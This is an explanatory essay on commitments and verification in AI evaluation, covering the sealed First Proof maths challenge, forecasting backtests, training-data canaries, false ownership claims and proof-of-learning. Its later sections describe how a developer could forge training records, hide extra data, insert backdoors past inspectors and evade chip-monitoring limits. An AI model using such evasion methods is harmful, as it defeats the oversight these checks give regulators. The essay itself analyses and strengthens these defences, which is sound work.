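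On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten unpublished questions from their own research. One asks whether every network contains a large group of points that are only lightly connected to each other, in a precisely defined sense. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), the mathematicians had already solved each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and the proofs had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any public forum. They put the encrypted answers on the project's website and promised to make them readable on February 13. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

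### What the encryption protected

A system that produced a correct proof before February 13 could not have copied the authors' proof unless someone had leaked it. It might still have found another published proof that the authors did not know about. To reduce this risk, the authors first tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models and kept only those for which the models found no earlier answer.

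The authors acknowledge that this precaution created a leak of its own, because they had typed the questions into Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. They switched off the setting that lets the companies train on users' chats, but Google still keeps such chats for 3 days and OpenAI keeps them for 30. As the authors read the terms of service, OpenAI may keep a chat longer once it has removed the link to the user, and Google may keep chats for up to three years if its human reviewers have seen them.

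The authors tried to keep their answers private throughout, so a company that looked at the chats would presumably have gained extra time with the questions but no proof to copy. The authors do not suggest that any company looked. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI both later attempted the ten questions, and outsiders have only the companies' internal rules to assure them that neither looked at the chats.

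The encrypted files also seem to protect the solvers by preventing the examiners from adjusting their own answers after reading the attempts. But according to the Stanford notes on commitments, encryption alone does not commit anyone to a single text, since a second key may decrypt the same file to a different one.

### One ciphertext with two answers

The one-time pad, the simplest strong cipher, shows the problem. It hides a message by adding a random key of the same length. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25. To decrypt the message, the recipient subtracts the key and adds 26 to any negative result.

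Suppose an examiner asks whether a certain conjecture is true and posts the ciphertext XLXEL as his sealed answer. He has two keys ready:

| | Letters | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | X L X E L | 23, 11, 23, 4, 11 |
| Key 1 | Q X M B T | 16, 23, 12, 1, 19 |
| Ciphertext minus key 1 | H O L D S | 7, 14, 11, 3, 18 |
| Key 2 | S L P T T | 18, 11, 15, 19, 19 |
| Ciphertext minus key 2 | F A I L S | 5, 0, 8, 11, 18 |

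If he releases the first key, he said all along that the conjecture holds. If he releases the second, he said that it fails. He does not even need to prepare the second key in advance. For a ciphertext c and any other message m′ of the same length, the key

k′ = c − m′

opens c to m′, so he can wait until the last evening, read everyone's attempts and compute whichever key he likes. The one-time pad therefore hides the message perfectly and does not bind the sender at all.

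Most modern ciphers use a short key, often of 256 bits, which greatly limits how far someone can change the decrypted text by choosing a different key. A five-page proof might take up 120,000 bits. A given ciphertext can decrypt to at most 2^256 of the 2^120,000 possible texts of that length, so if an examiner thinks of a better proof on February 12, there is almost certainly no key that produces it.

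He may still be able to cheat if he plans ahead. AES-GCM, one of the most widely used encryption methods, includes a check that detects tampering by outsiders. Cryptographers have shown that a sender who picks two keys can build a single AES-GCM ciphertext that passes this check under both and decrypts to two different readable files. Each file contains gibberish where the other has its text, and the sender puts the gibberish in parts that a viewer program ignores. Stevens and his colleagues hid their computed blocks in much the same way in their twelve election forecasts.

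Examiners can easily fix this by publishing a salted hash of the answers next to the encrypted file, as described at the start of the report, and releasing the salt along with the key. They could instead publish a hash of the key. A given key decrypts a given ciphertext to only one text, so committing to the key also commits them to the answers, and a 256-bit random key is already too hard to guess to need a salt. An outside witness must also hold the ciphertext and the hash, because the examiners could change the files on their own website. Anyone who downloaded the First Proof files before February 13 could have been that witness.

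Whether the February files bound their authors therefore depends on the cipher and on how the organisers used it. This matters less in mathematics than in a quiz, because an examiner can't make a false theorem true by swapping files, and experts can check a released proof. A solver's proof can also be right without resembling the sealed one. A dishonest examiner would gain most if his own proof had a gap, since he could repair it with an idea from a solver's attempt and claim he had never needed the help. A binding commitment would expose this, and would show that the examiners had ten answers when they asked the questions.

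### OpenAI's attempts and the missing hash

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and shared its attempts at 12:00 a.m. Pacific time on February 14. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of the attempts (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) have a high chance of being correct. OpenAI at first thought its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

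The organisers had planned to open the answers just before midnight on February 13. If they also meant Pacific time, OpenAI had only minutes to copy anything, far too little time to rewrite several research proofs. The failure on problem 2 also counts against copying. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI or any other company published a hash of its attempts before the answers opened. A hash would let readers check exactly which text OpenAI had before the deadline without relying on time zones, which would be useful because OpenAI later issued an updated version with a new appendix.

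Another 2026 mathematics contest includes this step in its procedure. The Ramanujan Machine, a project best known for finding conjectures by computer, lists a SHA-256 hash and a time, such as 23:23:04 UTC on July 1, for each submission to its challenge. The contest credits proofs of open conjectures in order of submission, so the time matters to solvers as well as sceptics. The list also shows how many submissions each person has made.

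How much of the work people did on OpenAI's result is harder to establish, and a hash would not have shown it. OpenAI says staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify them. Staff also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT to check and format it, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training that week. It solved problems 9 and 10 first, problem 6 later, and problem 4 two days after that.

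OpenAI concedes that the process "was not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes the human prompting as "rule-breaking". Choosing the best attempt is selective disclosure on a small scale, and it raises a model's apparent success rate much as picking the best of many outcomes in a trial makes a drug look more effective.

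Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research system built on its Gemini model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of its answers, compared with about five for OpenAI's model. The organisers did not grade the attempts, so no single panel applied the same standard to both, and the counts do not establish a winner. Sealing the answers ruled out one way of cheating, but the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check and that it was hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

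### The second and third batches

The organisers responded by running the tests for the second batch themselves, and they owned the computers, the input files and the script that controlled each run (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system had to use only publicly available models and solve the ten problems in one go within 24 hours, with no human input, while the organisers recorded its output. Some of the systems were harnesses, programs that call one or more AI models repeatedly and check their work. Thirty mathematicians then graded the solutions, which were labelled with random animal names so that the graders did not know which system had written each one.

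The organisers also tried to close the leak from the preliminary tests. This time the problem authors used models only through a service with "zero data retention", meaning that the provider promises not to store the chats. They left out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available on those terms. Outsiders cannot verify this promise, but it is better than a policy that lets the provider store chats for 30 days.

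Before the tests, each problem author also had to describe in writing what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that a problem the AI solved must have been easy. Richard Schwartz, whose problem concerned paper Möbius bands, wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier published proof could solve it fairly quickly, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his earlier proof into the new setting. Several solutions contained wording and even labels from the earlier proof without citing it.

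Readers have to trust the organisers about when he wrote that, because the organisers published the statements on June 10, together with the results. If they had posted a hash of the ten statements before testing began on May 28, readers could have verified that the statements already existed by then.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution with at most minor errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this is not the score of any one system. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers count six correct solutions and a technical failure on one problem. They count four correct solutions for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was tested with a single query per problem. The organisers' later press release implies seven for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT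 5.5 Pro.

These figures do not measure how much of mathematics AI can do. In the preliminary tests, several strong models failed to solve any of the ten problems, and the organisers dropped two others because a model showed how to derive the answer from existing papers.

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch on October 14. The organisers had run the tests between October 2 and 5, on ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages:

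| System | Main models used | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

An answer counts as correct even if it contains small, easily fixed errors. A wrong answer could now earn a negative score, to discourage systems from submitting proofs that waste a referee's time. Siege declined to answer five of the problems. ProofCouncil's nine correct answers cost $1,888, while querying GPT-6 Astra directly once for each problem cost $36 in total. Both solved two more problems than in June, but the problems and the scoring rules had changed, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate.

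Each batch works as a sealed test only once. After the third batch's solutions came out, the developers of another system, Ansatz, ran it on the same ten problems. They worked offline and removed the authors' statements from the input so that the system would not see the intended answers, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). These precautions are sensible, but readers have to take the developers' word for them. A second language model, rather than a panel of referees, compared the results with the published answers. First Proof needs ten new problems for each batch and plans the next one for January 2027.

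### Training cutoffs

Using newer questions is an easier way to avoid answers that a model has already seen. A model's training data contains nothing from after its training cutoff, so the model should not have seen an answer that first appeared later. Abouzaid and his co-authors describe a test called RealMath, which automatically collects research questions from papers posted after the cutoff of the model it is testing.

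People can test a model's forecasting by backtesting, which means asking it about events that happened after its training cutoff. In November 2026, for example, they might ask a model with a January 2026 cutoff who would win an election held in March, then score the answer at once. This gives them results in an afternoon instead of months.

The method depends on a training cutoff date supplied by the developer. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, and a single cutoff date can mislead even when the developer is honest. Companies train models in stages, and data from a later stage, such as example conversations, may mention events that the main training data does not. A company may also update a model without changing its name.

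Outsiders can prove a stated cutoff wrong but have trouble proving it right. If the model knows the result of the March election without searching, the January cutoff is false. If it claims not to know, it may still have read a few articles that shift its guess towards the winner. Small leaks can matter. Suppose a model can predict 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, but its training data included the answers to a fifth of them. If it gets all of those right, its expected score is

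0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

A reader could easily mistake those six points for better judgement.

When a model's files are public, the date people downloaded them can establish the latest possible training cutoff without any statement from the developer. If thousands of people downloaded the files in February, the model cannot have learned the result of a March election from its training. This does not work for a model that people can use only through the company's servers, unless the company published a hash of the files in February and can prove that it is still running those files.

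### How the future leaks into a backtest

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many kinds of later information can leak into a backtest. An accurate training cutoff prevents only some of these leaks.

Web search can leak answers into a backtest. Forecasters need recent news, so a backtest often lets the model search for pages dated before the event. But a page may keep its original date after someone edits it, and an old article may show current headlines in its margin. Search rankings can also hint at the outcome, even when the pages haven't changed. If an obscure politician becomes president in March, a search engine may place old articles about her near the top because so many people have since looked for them. A model that searches pages from January for "candidates" and finds three profiles of her has a hint that no one had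 in January.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. Someone who writes questions in November about the previous spring remembers what made the news. They are more likely to ask whether a particular bank would fail if they know it did, because few people would otherwise have thought to ask.

Using old questions that people asked at the time does not fully solve this. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecasting site posted 100 questions asking "Will this happen before 2030?", and that 20 of the events had happened by the end of 2026. Unless some of the other events have become impossible, none of the other 80 questions can be answered no until 2030. A tester who uses only the questions that already have answers will therefore have 20 questions, all answered yes, and a program that always says yes will score 100%. In the full set, only a fifth of the questions have been answered yes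 so far. To avoid this, a tester should choose questions by the date they were due to resolve, and include all of them.

### Forecasts recorded before the event

A live test avoids these leaks because the answer does not exist yet, but the examiners must show when each forecast was made. If developers reported their own results afterwards, they could leave out the failures, as drug companies could once leave whole trials unpublished.

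ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly gives AI systems new questions about events that have not happened yet. Some questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Others come from data series such as share prices, from which the organisers can produce many questions automatically. The systems must submit their forecasts by a deadline, and the organisers score the forecasts as the outcomes become known. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which programs enter forecasts on its questions and compete for prizes. It also collects forecasts on some of the questions from a team of experienced human forecasters for comparison.

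In both cases, the organiser receives the forecast before the event and keeps it, so the developer can't change it later. The usual way to score it is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the result o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not:

score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

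In the original ForecastBench study of 2024, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, did better than the best language model. Experienced forecasters also beat the AI programs in Metaculus's early tournaments. These results are too old to describe the models of late 2026.

Sealed storage does not stop a program in a live test from searching the web for a prediction market's current price and repeating it as its forecast. The forecast will be correctly dated and probably quite accurate, but it will reflect the traders' judgment rather than the program's. Metaculus reduces this problem by hiding its users' forecasts from competing programs until the programs have answered.

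Luck is harder to remove, because many questions depend on the same event. If 40 out of 100 questions depend on who wins one election, a program that strongly favours the eventual winner can rank first after one good guess. A developer can exploit this by entering several versions of a program that favour different outcomes, just as a forecaster can use twelve names to predict twelve different winners.

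The organiser must also be trusted not to change the forecasts. It could remove most of the need for this trust by sending a hash of all the submissions to an outside witness at each deadline. The forecasts would still be private while the questions were open.

The main drawback of a live test is the wait. OpenAI's entry in First Proof was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in October. Either model's forecasts about the following summer could be scored only after newer models had probably replaced both, so live tests favour questions that resolve within weeks. A model that does well on those questions may still be poor at predicting the next five years.

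## Proving what a model was trained on

Outsiders usually have to take a developer's word for many facts about its model, including the training cutoff. A newspaper may accuse a company of training on its articles, or a rival may accuse it of copying a model, and the accuser has to prove this from outside the company. In other cases, a developer has to show an inspector how it trained a model, perhaps because a law or treaty limits the data or computing power it may use. The accuser could fake evidence in the first kind of case and the developer could fake it in the second, so the two kinds need different commitments.

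### Why a low loss does not prove training

Getty Images has sued Stability AI, and The New York Times has sued OpenAI, for training on their work without permission. One kind of evidence could be the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given text. A model usually has a lower loss on text from its training data than on similar text outside it. An accuser could therefore compute the loss on an article and, if it is below some threshold, conclude that the developer trained on the article. Researchers call this membership inference.

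A judge would want to know how often this test gives a positive result when the developer didn't train on the article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can calculate this false positive rate for a large commercial model. In their thought experiment, the developer gathers all its data, including the article, and tosses a coin to decide whether to remove the article before training. The false positive rate is the share of training runs without the article in which the test would still give a positive result. Measuring it would require training the model many times without the article. Outsiders don't know what the rest of the data was, and repeating the training would be far too expensive even if they did.

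An easier way to check for false positives is to try the test on articles published after the training cutoff, which the developer cannot have used. But the model may predict newer articles worse simply because they mention newer events. Even perfectly matched articles would not be enough, because the accuser has only one model to examine. Suppose half of all training runs without the disputed article would produce a model with a low loss on it and a high loss on everything else. The test would then give a false positive half the time, but trying it on other articles would reveal no errors.

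Meeus and colleagues tried to remove the difference in dates by comparing scientific papers posted in the month before a model's cutoff with papers posted in the month after. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer may have downloaded its papers long before the cutoff. The test would then examine papers the developer never used and miss the older ones it did use.

Maini and colleagues suggested that an author could compare a model's loss on the published text with its loss on unpublished drafts. To show how this can fail, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and other freely licensed pages but leaves out the books. The model will still have a lower loss on the real text than on a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia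 has plenty of pages about Harry Potter. Publishing a text changes what other people write, which can lower a model's loss on that text even if the model was never trained on it.

### A random string in a web page

Zhang and colleagues recommend a test that avoids this problem. Before posting an article, the publisher hides a random string, called a canary, in it. This could be a nine-digit number in a part of the page's code that browsers do not display. With a commitment added, the test has four steps.

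1. The publisher makes a list of 1,000 strings of the same kind and draws one at random.
2. It posts the article with the drawn string, and on the same day sends a salted hash of the list and the draw to an external witness.
3. After the developer releases a model, the publisher opens the commitment and computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings.
4. It ranks the strings from the lowest loss to the highest and finds the place of the one it drew.

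If the developer did not train on the string, the model contains no information about the draw. The publisher might as well have made the draw after the ranking, so each place on the list is equally likely. The probability of first place is 1 in 1,000, or p = 0.001. For a list of K strings, the general rule is

P(drawn string ranks in the top k | model independent of the draw) ≤ k/K

This holds for any model, even one that happens to favour certain strings, so nobody has to train a second model.

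The test fails if the accuser can choose the string after seeing the model. One of the 1,000 strings will always have the lowest loss, so a dishonest publisher could find it, claim to have hidden it in the article a year ago, and edit the old page on its website to match. An innocent developer would then lose every time instead of once in 1,000 times. Zhang and colleagues assume in their proof that the string is drawn independently of the model, and a timestamped commitment lets a court check this.

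The commitment has to cover the whole list. A publisher that had fixed only its own string could later invent 999 alternatives to which the model assigns a lower probability. The commitment also has to cover every page that contains a canary. Otherwise the publisher could report only its best result, like a trial that measures many outcomes and reports one. If it hid a different canary in each of 1,000 articles, it would have about a 63% chance that at least one ranked first in its list, even if the developer had trained on none of the articles.

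A publisher that declares all its canaries in advance can combine their results. If 20 canaries each come from a separate random draw, and the model wasn't trained on them, the chance that all 20 land in the top half of their lists is at most (1/2)^20, or about one in a million, even though any one of those results would be weak evidence.

A timestamp doesn't show that the draw was random. The publisher may have picked a string such as 123456789, which any model could easily predict. To rule this out, the publisher could first commit to the list and a secret value, then pick the string using a hash of that value and the next number from a randomness beacon. The publisher could not then control the result, and the secret value would keep the developer from working out the string from the beacon.

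A p-value of 0.001 is the chance that the model would rank the string first if the developer had not trained on it, not the chance that the developer is innocent. To weigh the evidence, the court also needs the chance that the model would rank the string first if the developer had trained on it. If that were 30%, first place would multiply the odds of guilt by 300. A poor rank would prove little, because models do not memorise everything and a developer can strip hidden text from pages before training. Even first place shows only that the developer trained on the string, which may have come from someone else's copy of the page.

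### Evidence for texts already published

An author whose novel came out ten years ago cannot add a canary to the copies that developers have already collected. She may be able to get the model to reproduce the novel instead. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate of such evidence as roughly

number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

This assumes that the continuations are about equally likely before training. If she tries 1,000 prompts and each has a million plausible continuations, the rate is about 0.001. A match of several sentences is much stronger evidence, because the number of plausible continuations grows quickly with length. A prompt such as "1 2 3 4" proves nothing, since any model will answer "5 6 7 8".

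In its case against OpenAI, The New York Times gave ChatGPT the opening of an article about Russian bounties on coalition soldiers, and the model continued with the article's actual words. The article's date was never in doubt, so this evidence does not need a sealed draw. But if a lawyer tries 100,000 prompts and shows the court only the best ten, the formula gives the right answer only if the court knows how many he tried.

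An owner who uses a language model to write or reword new text can watermark that text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the software slightly favours green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text will slightly favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues report that people can detect this even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. The owner should commit to the key before publishing the text, because an accuser who can try millions of keys afterwards will find one that fits the model by chance.

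### False claims to own a model

A company that suspects a rival of stealing its model faces a similar problem, since the rival may have retrained the stolen model a little to disguise it. Researchers have proposed giving each model some rare mistakes that a copy would inherit. An owner might train an image classifier to mislabel 100 particular pictures. If a rival's classifier makes most of the same mistakes, the owner accuses the rival of copying it.

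*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines this method under conditions that favour an honest rival. The accuser must commit to its model, the pictures and the wrong labels, and obtain a timestamp before the rival's model exists. The judge accepts the claim only if both models give enough of the wrong labels, the commitment opens correctly, and the accuser's timestamp is earlier.

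A dishonest accuser can meet every requirement. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it even though it still looks normal to people, and other classifiers trained for the same task on different data often mislabel it too. The accuser trains a model and several others like it, adjusts 100 pictures until all the models mislabel them, and then commits to the pictures. If a rival later trains a classifier independently for the same task, it will probably make the same mistakes on those pictures.

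Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six ownership schemes. In the table, the accuser's and the rival's models have different designs and training data. The last two columns show the score a claim needs under Adi, one of the six schemes, named after its first author. The judge can set that score at the average of the scores of independent and copied models or, more strictly, at the score of the lowest-scoring copy.

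| Rival's model | Wrong labels in common | Needed, average | Needed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Classifier for ten kinds of ImageNet photograph | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

At the average threshold, false claims succeeded against all six schemes. The paper says that only Li (b) resisted them at the strict threshold. It did so on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where a claim needed a perfect score, but not on Rekognition. However, the paper's figures show that DAWN also resisted in the hardest CIFAR-10 test, with a score of 69.3% against a threshold of 76%. Making the deceptive pictures took less than 20 minutes on one chip, not counting the time to train the accuser's models.

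The timestamps in these attacks are genuine, and the accuser did commit before seeing the rival's model. The judge wrongly treats shared errors as evidence of copying when the accuser has chosen errors that nearly every model makes. A canary test avoids this problem because it compares the accuser's string with 999 others that the accuser was equally likely to draw.

The judge can get this protection by choosing the pictures, but for some schemes, each owner would then have to contact the judge before releasing a model, even though most models never lead to a dispute. The judge could instead train several independent models and reject any claim that would also succeed against them. But an accuser that files many claims could learn how the judge's models behave and design pictures that pass this check, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or making them expensive.

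A rival can also train its model to resist altered pictures. When the researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, the share of matching errors fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still slightly above the average threshold in the table. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points. *FIT-Print* (2025) again found that false claims succeed against existing methods that identify a model by its answers to test inputs, and it proposed a method to resist such claims.

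### Recording a training run

A developer that wants to prove how it trained a model has far more evidence than any outsider. The behaviour of a model depends on its weights, a long list of numbers. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps. At each step the developer takes a batch of b data items, computes for each item a gradient g, which gives the direction in which that item's loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the other way:

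new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b)/b

where η sets the size of the step.

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that developers record the training process. The record contains the weights saved at intervals, the data items used between saves, signatures of those items, and settings such as the learning rate. An inspector can start from one set of saved weights, repeat the recorded steps and check whether the result matches the next set. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector must allow for small differences.

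The purpose was to settle who had trained a model. A thief gets only the final weights, while the real developer has the whole record of its training. The idea was that inventing a plausible record would take a thief at least as much work as training a model honestly.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data to developers and use such records to check that they had trained on nothing else. A developer might, for example, train first on data it had scraped privately and then on the trust's data. To detect this, the trust would ask for encrypted copies of the saved weights and repeat parts of the training. The paper acknowledges that companies may be unwilling to reveal their weights.

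Later papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), attacked the scheme. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, summarise the known attacks. The crudest is to claim that training started from the finished weights. An inspector can check that the starting weights look random, but a forger can pass such checks with starting weights that are close to the final ones. A forger can also add faint noise to data items so that their gradients push the weights in the direction he needs, or get a similar effect by choosing the order of genuine items.

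### Different data, same steps

A developer can forge a record of its own model more easily than a thief can, because it already has the genuine record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in the context of the right to be forgotten. European law lets people withdraw their data, and a developer might have to prove that it had retrained a model without that data. The researchers found that the developer could rewrite the record instead of retraining the model.

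The weakness is that each training step uses only the average of the gradients. Take a model with a single weight and a batch of three items with gradients 5, 1 and 0, which average 2. If the person who supplied the first item withdraws her data, the developer can look for three other items with gradients 3, 2 and 1, which also average 2, and put them in the record in place of the original batch without changing the weights. An inspector who repeats the step will get the recorded result and won't find her data in the record.

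A real model has millions or billions of weights, so an exact match is unlikely, but the inspector accepts a small error anyway. Thudi and colleagues show that larger batches make a match easier to find. Let σ² be the total variance of the update that a single random item would produce. The chance that a batch's average update differs from the overall average by ε or more is at most

σ²/(bε²)

If σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10% for a batch of 1,000 items. Two independent batches are then within 0.2 of each other at least 81% of the time, since 0.9² = 0.81. With 10,000 items per batch, the figure rises to 98%. The developer can also try many batches and keep the best.

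The theory assumes that the developer can use batches of any size and draw unlimited data from the same source. The researchers say they also forged updates for standard models and datasets, but whether a forgery passes depends on how much error the inspector allows. They call the right tolerance an open question and accept that a stricter check might catch a particular forgery. They also say their result does not defeat proof-of-learning as a defence against thieves, who do not have the original record.

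The result means that a plausible record cannot prove that a developer left something out of the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) asks how a model's owner can rebut a claim that particular data was used in training, and a developer facing such a claim would want that proof. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check the procedure the developer followed, because the auditor can't determine it from the weights or the record.

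### Fixing the data before training starts

A timestamp could make this forgery harder. If the developer hashed each batch as it used it and sent the hash to an external witness, it could not swap the batch years later when someone asked for her data back. But a developer that planned to cheat from the start could train on the real batch, search for a substitute, and commit to that instead. The developer therefore has to commit to its batches before training, when nobody knows which weights the run will pass through.

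Choi and colleagues achieve this by making the training run depend on a hash of the data. The developer hashes every item, d₁ to dₐ, and hashes the results together with a number r:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The value s is a seed, which a public algorithm turns into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document changes s, which gives completely different starting weights and a different order. A forger has to fix the items before he knows the weights, so he can no longer design items to push the weights in a chosen direction. The last items in the order stay out of training, and the inspector uses them for comparison.

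The training run's starting weights depend on the whole dataset, so the run must have begun after the developer settled on the data.

The developer still picks r, a 32-bit number that lets it run several experiments on the same data and allows about 4.3 billion seeds per dataset. That is far too few to find a particular order by luck, since even 100 items have about 10^158 possible orders. But the developer can try several runs and show the inspector only the one it likes. Replacing r with a number that a beacon publishes after the developer has sent the data's hash to an external witness could remove this choice. The witness's record would also show when the run could first have started, which the seed alone does not.

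### Checking one training run

Repeating a whole training run would expose most forgeries, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues save most of the work with a clue that they discovered in their experiments. A model remembers an item best just after training on it, and then gradually forgets it. They measure this as

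memorisation of item d = average loss on held-out items − loss on d

If the record says that the developer used an item between two sets of saved weights, the item's memorisation should jump between them.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They saved the weights every 1,000 steps, which divided the 18,000-step run into 18 segments. To check such a run, an inspector receives the data, code, settings and all the saved weights.

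1. Confirm that the last saved weights are those of the model in question.
2. Hash the data to get the seed, and use the seed to compute the required order and the held-out items.
3. Generate the starting weights from the seed. If they differ from the recorded ones, reject the record.
4. In each segment, pick 1% of the items at random and compute their losses before and after the segment.
5. Test whether the developer used the required order. In a false order, an item has an even chance of showing a larger jump in memorisation than the median training item. If 70 out of 100 do so, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1 in 25,000.
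6. Estimate how much of the segment the developer might have skipped. About 10% of held-out items fall in the bottom tenth for memorisation jumps among held-out items. If only 2% of the segment's items fall below the same level, the developer skipped at most about 0.02/0.10, or 20%, of them.
7. Look for sudden changes in the loss on held-out items, or for unusually large distances between neighbouring sets of weights.
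8. Retrain the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and check that the resulting weights are close to the recorded ones.

The reported cost of the new tests is 1.3% of the cost of training. The inspector needs the losses on a 1% sample before and after each segment, on a sample of held-out items, and on a sample from the rest of the training data. That makes four computations, each costing about a third as much as training on the same items:

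4 × 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%

Retraining is extra. In a run with 18 segments, each one the inspector repeats adds about 5.6%.

The tests caught several simulated forgeries. When the researchers joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later weights showed no sign of training on the data from before the join. The researchers then hid the jump by inventing intermediate weights, but those weights showed no sign of training on the data that had supposedly produced them. The estimate in step 6 also distinguished an honest segment from one in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

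Extra data is harder to find, since the inspector cannot test for items he doesn't know about. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, the memorisation tests did not detect it. An unusually large change in the weights revealed it, and retraining the segment confirmed it.

### What the checks miss

Choi and colleagues offered these tests as an initial proposal and listed attacks that the tests do not catch. A developer can add a modest amount of data in a few segments undetected, so the tests cannot show whether it trained on a particular copyrighted book. It can also insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, by adding a few items or making tiny changes to the weights. It might hide the large change in weights that would reveal extra data by secretly using a smaller step size than it reported. Combinations of attacks might evade tests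 that catch each attack on its own.

The seed's protection does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task. Those attempts are produced during training, so the developer cannot hash them beforehand. This is a serious limitation, because companies now use reinforcement learning heavily to train their leading models. The method can handle data that arrives in large instalments, with a new seed for each, as long as each instalment is complete before the developer trains on it.

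The inspector also needs chips that can closely reproduce the developer's calculations, and access to data and weights that the developer may consider its most valuable secrets.

### Enforcing limits on training

A perfect record of one training run does not show that the developer ran no others. This matters most if governments agree to restrict training. A developer could report a small, permitted run in full and say nothing about a large one on the same chips.

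*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes monitoring the chips to close this gap. Software built into each specialised AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would have to keep enough information about its training runs to explain every snapshot. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly assemble a large number of unmonitored ones. The plan does not cover consumer devices.

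The chip could save only a hash of the weights. When the inspector asked about a snapshot, the developer would produce weights that matched the hash and a record of the training that led to them. If the developer couldn't do this, that would suggest an undeclared training run.

The inspector would not have to read every chip. Suppose that a forbidden run used 5% of a country's registered chips and left a snapshot on each. If an inspector examined 100 chips at random, the chance of missing the run altogether would be

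0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

This works only if the register lists every chip and the owner cannot change the software on the chips, a condition that also applies to the phone that timestamps its own pictures.

A developer might also underreport how much training it did, or start from an older model and leave out the computing power used to train it. The seed in Choi and colleagues' method makes it difficult to hide the use of an older model, because that model's weights will not match the starting weights the seed produces. A developer with a legitimate reason to build on an older model would presumably have to hand over that model's record too.

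There is much less evidence that these methods would work at the scale of an international agreement than there is for certificate logs, which browsers already rely on. Shavit's paper sets out a design and divides it into technical problems for others to solve. Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on four chips, simulated most of the attacks on the small GPT-2 model, and examined the memory effect in published models with up to one billion weights. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training.

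Secrecy could be an even bigger obstacle between rival countries than between a company and its own government. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer might give the inspector only hashes of its data and weights, and load the actual files onto sealed computers when the inspector runs the tests. Both sides would still have to agree on who builds those computers, and each would need to be sure the other could not alter the results or copy the files.

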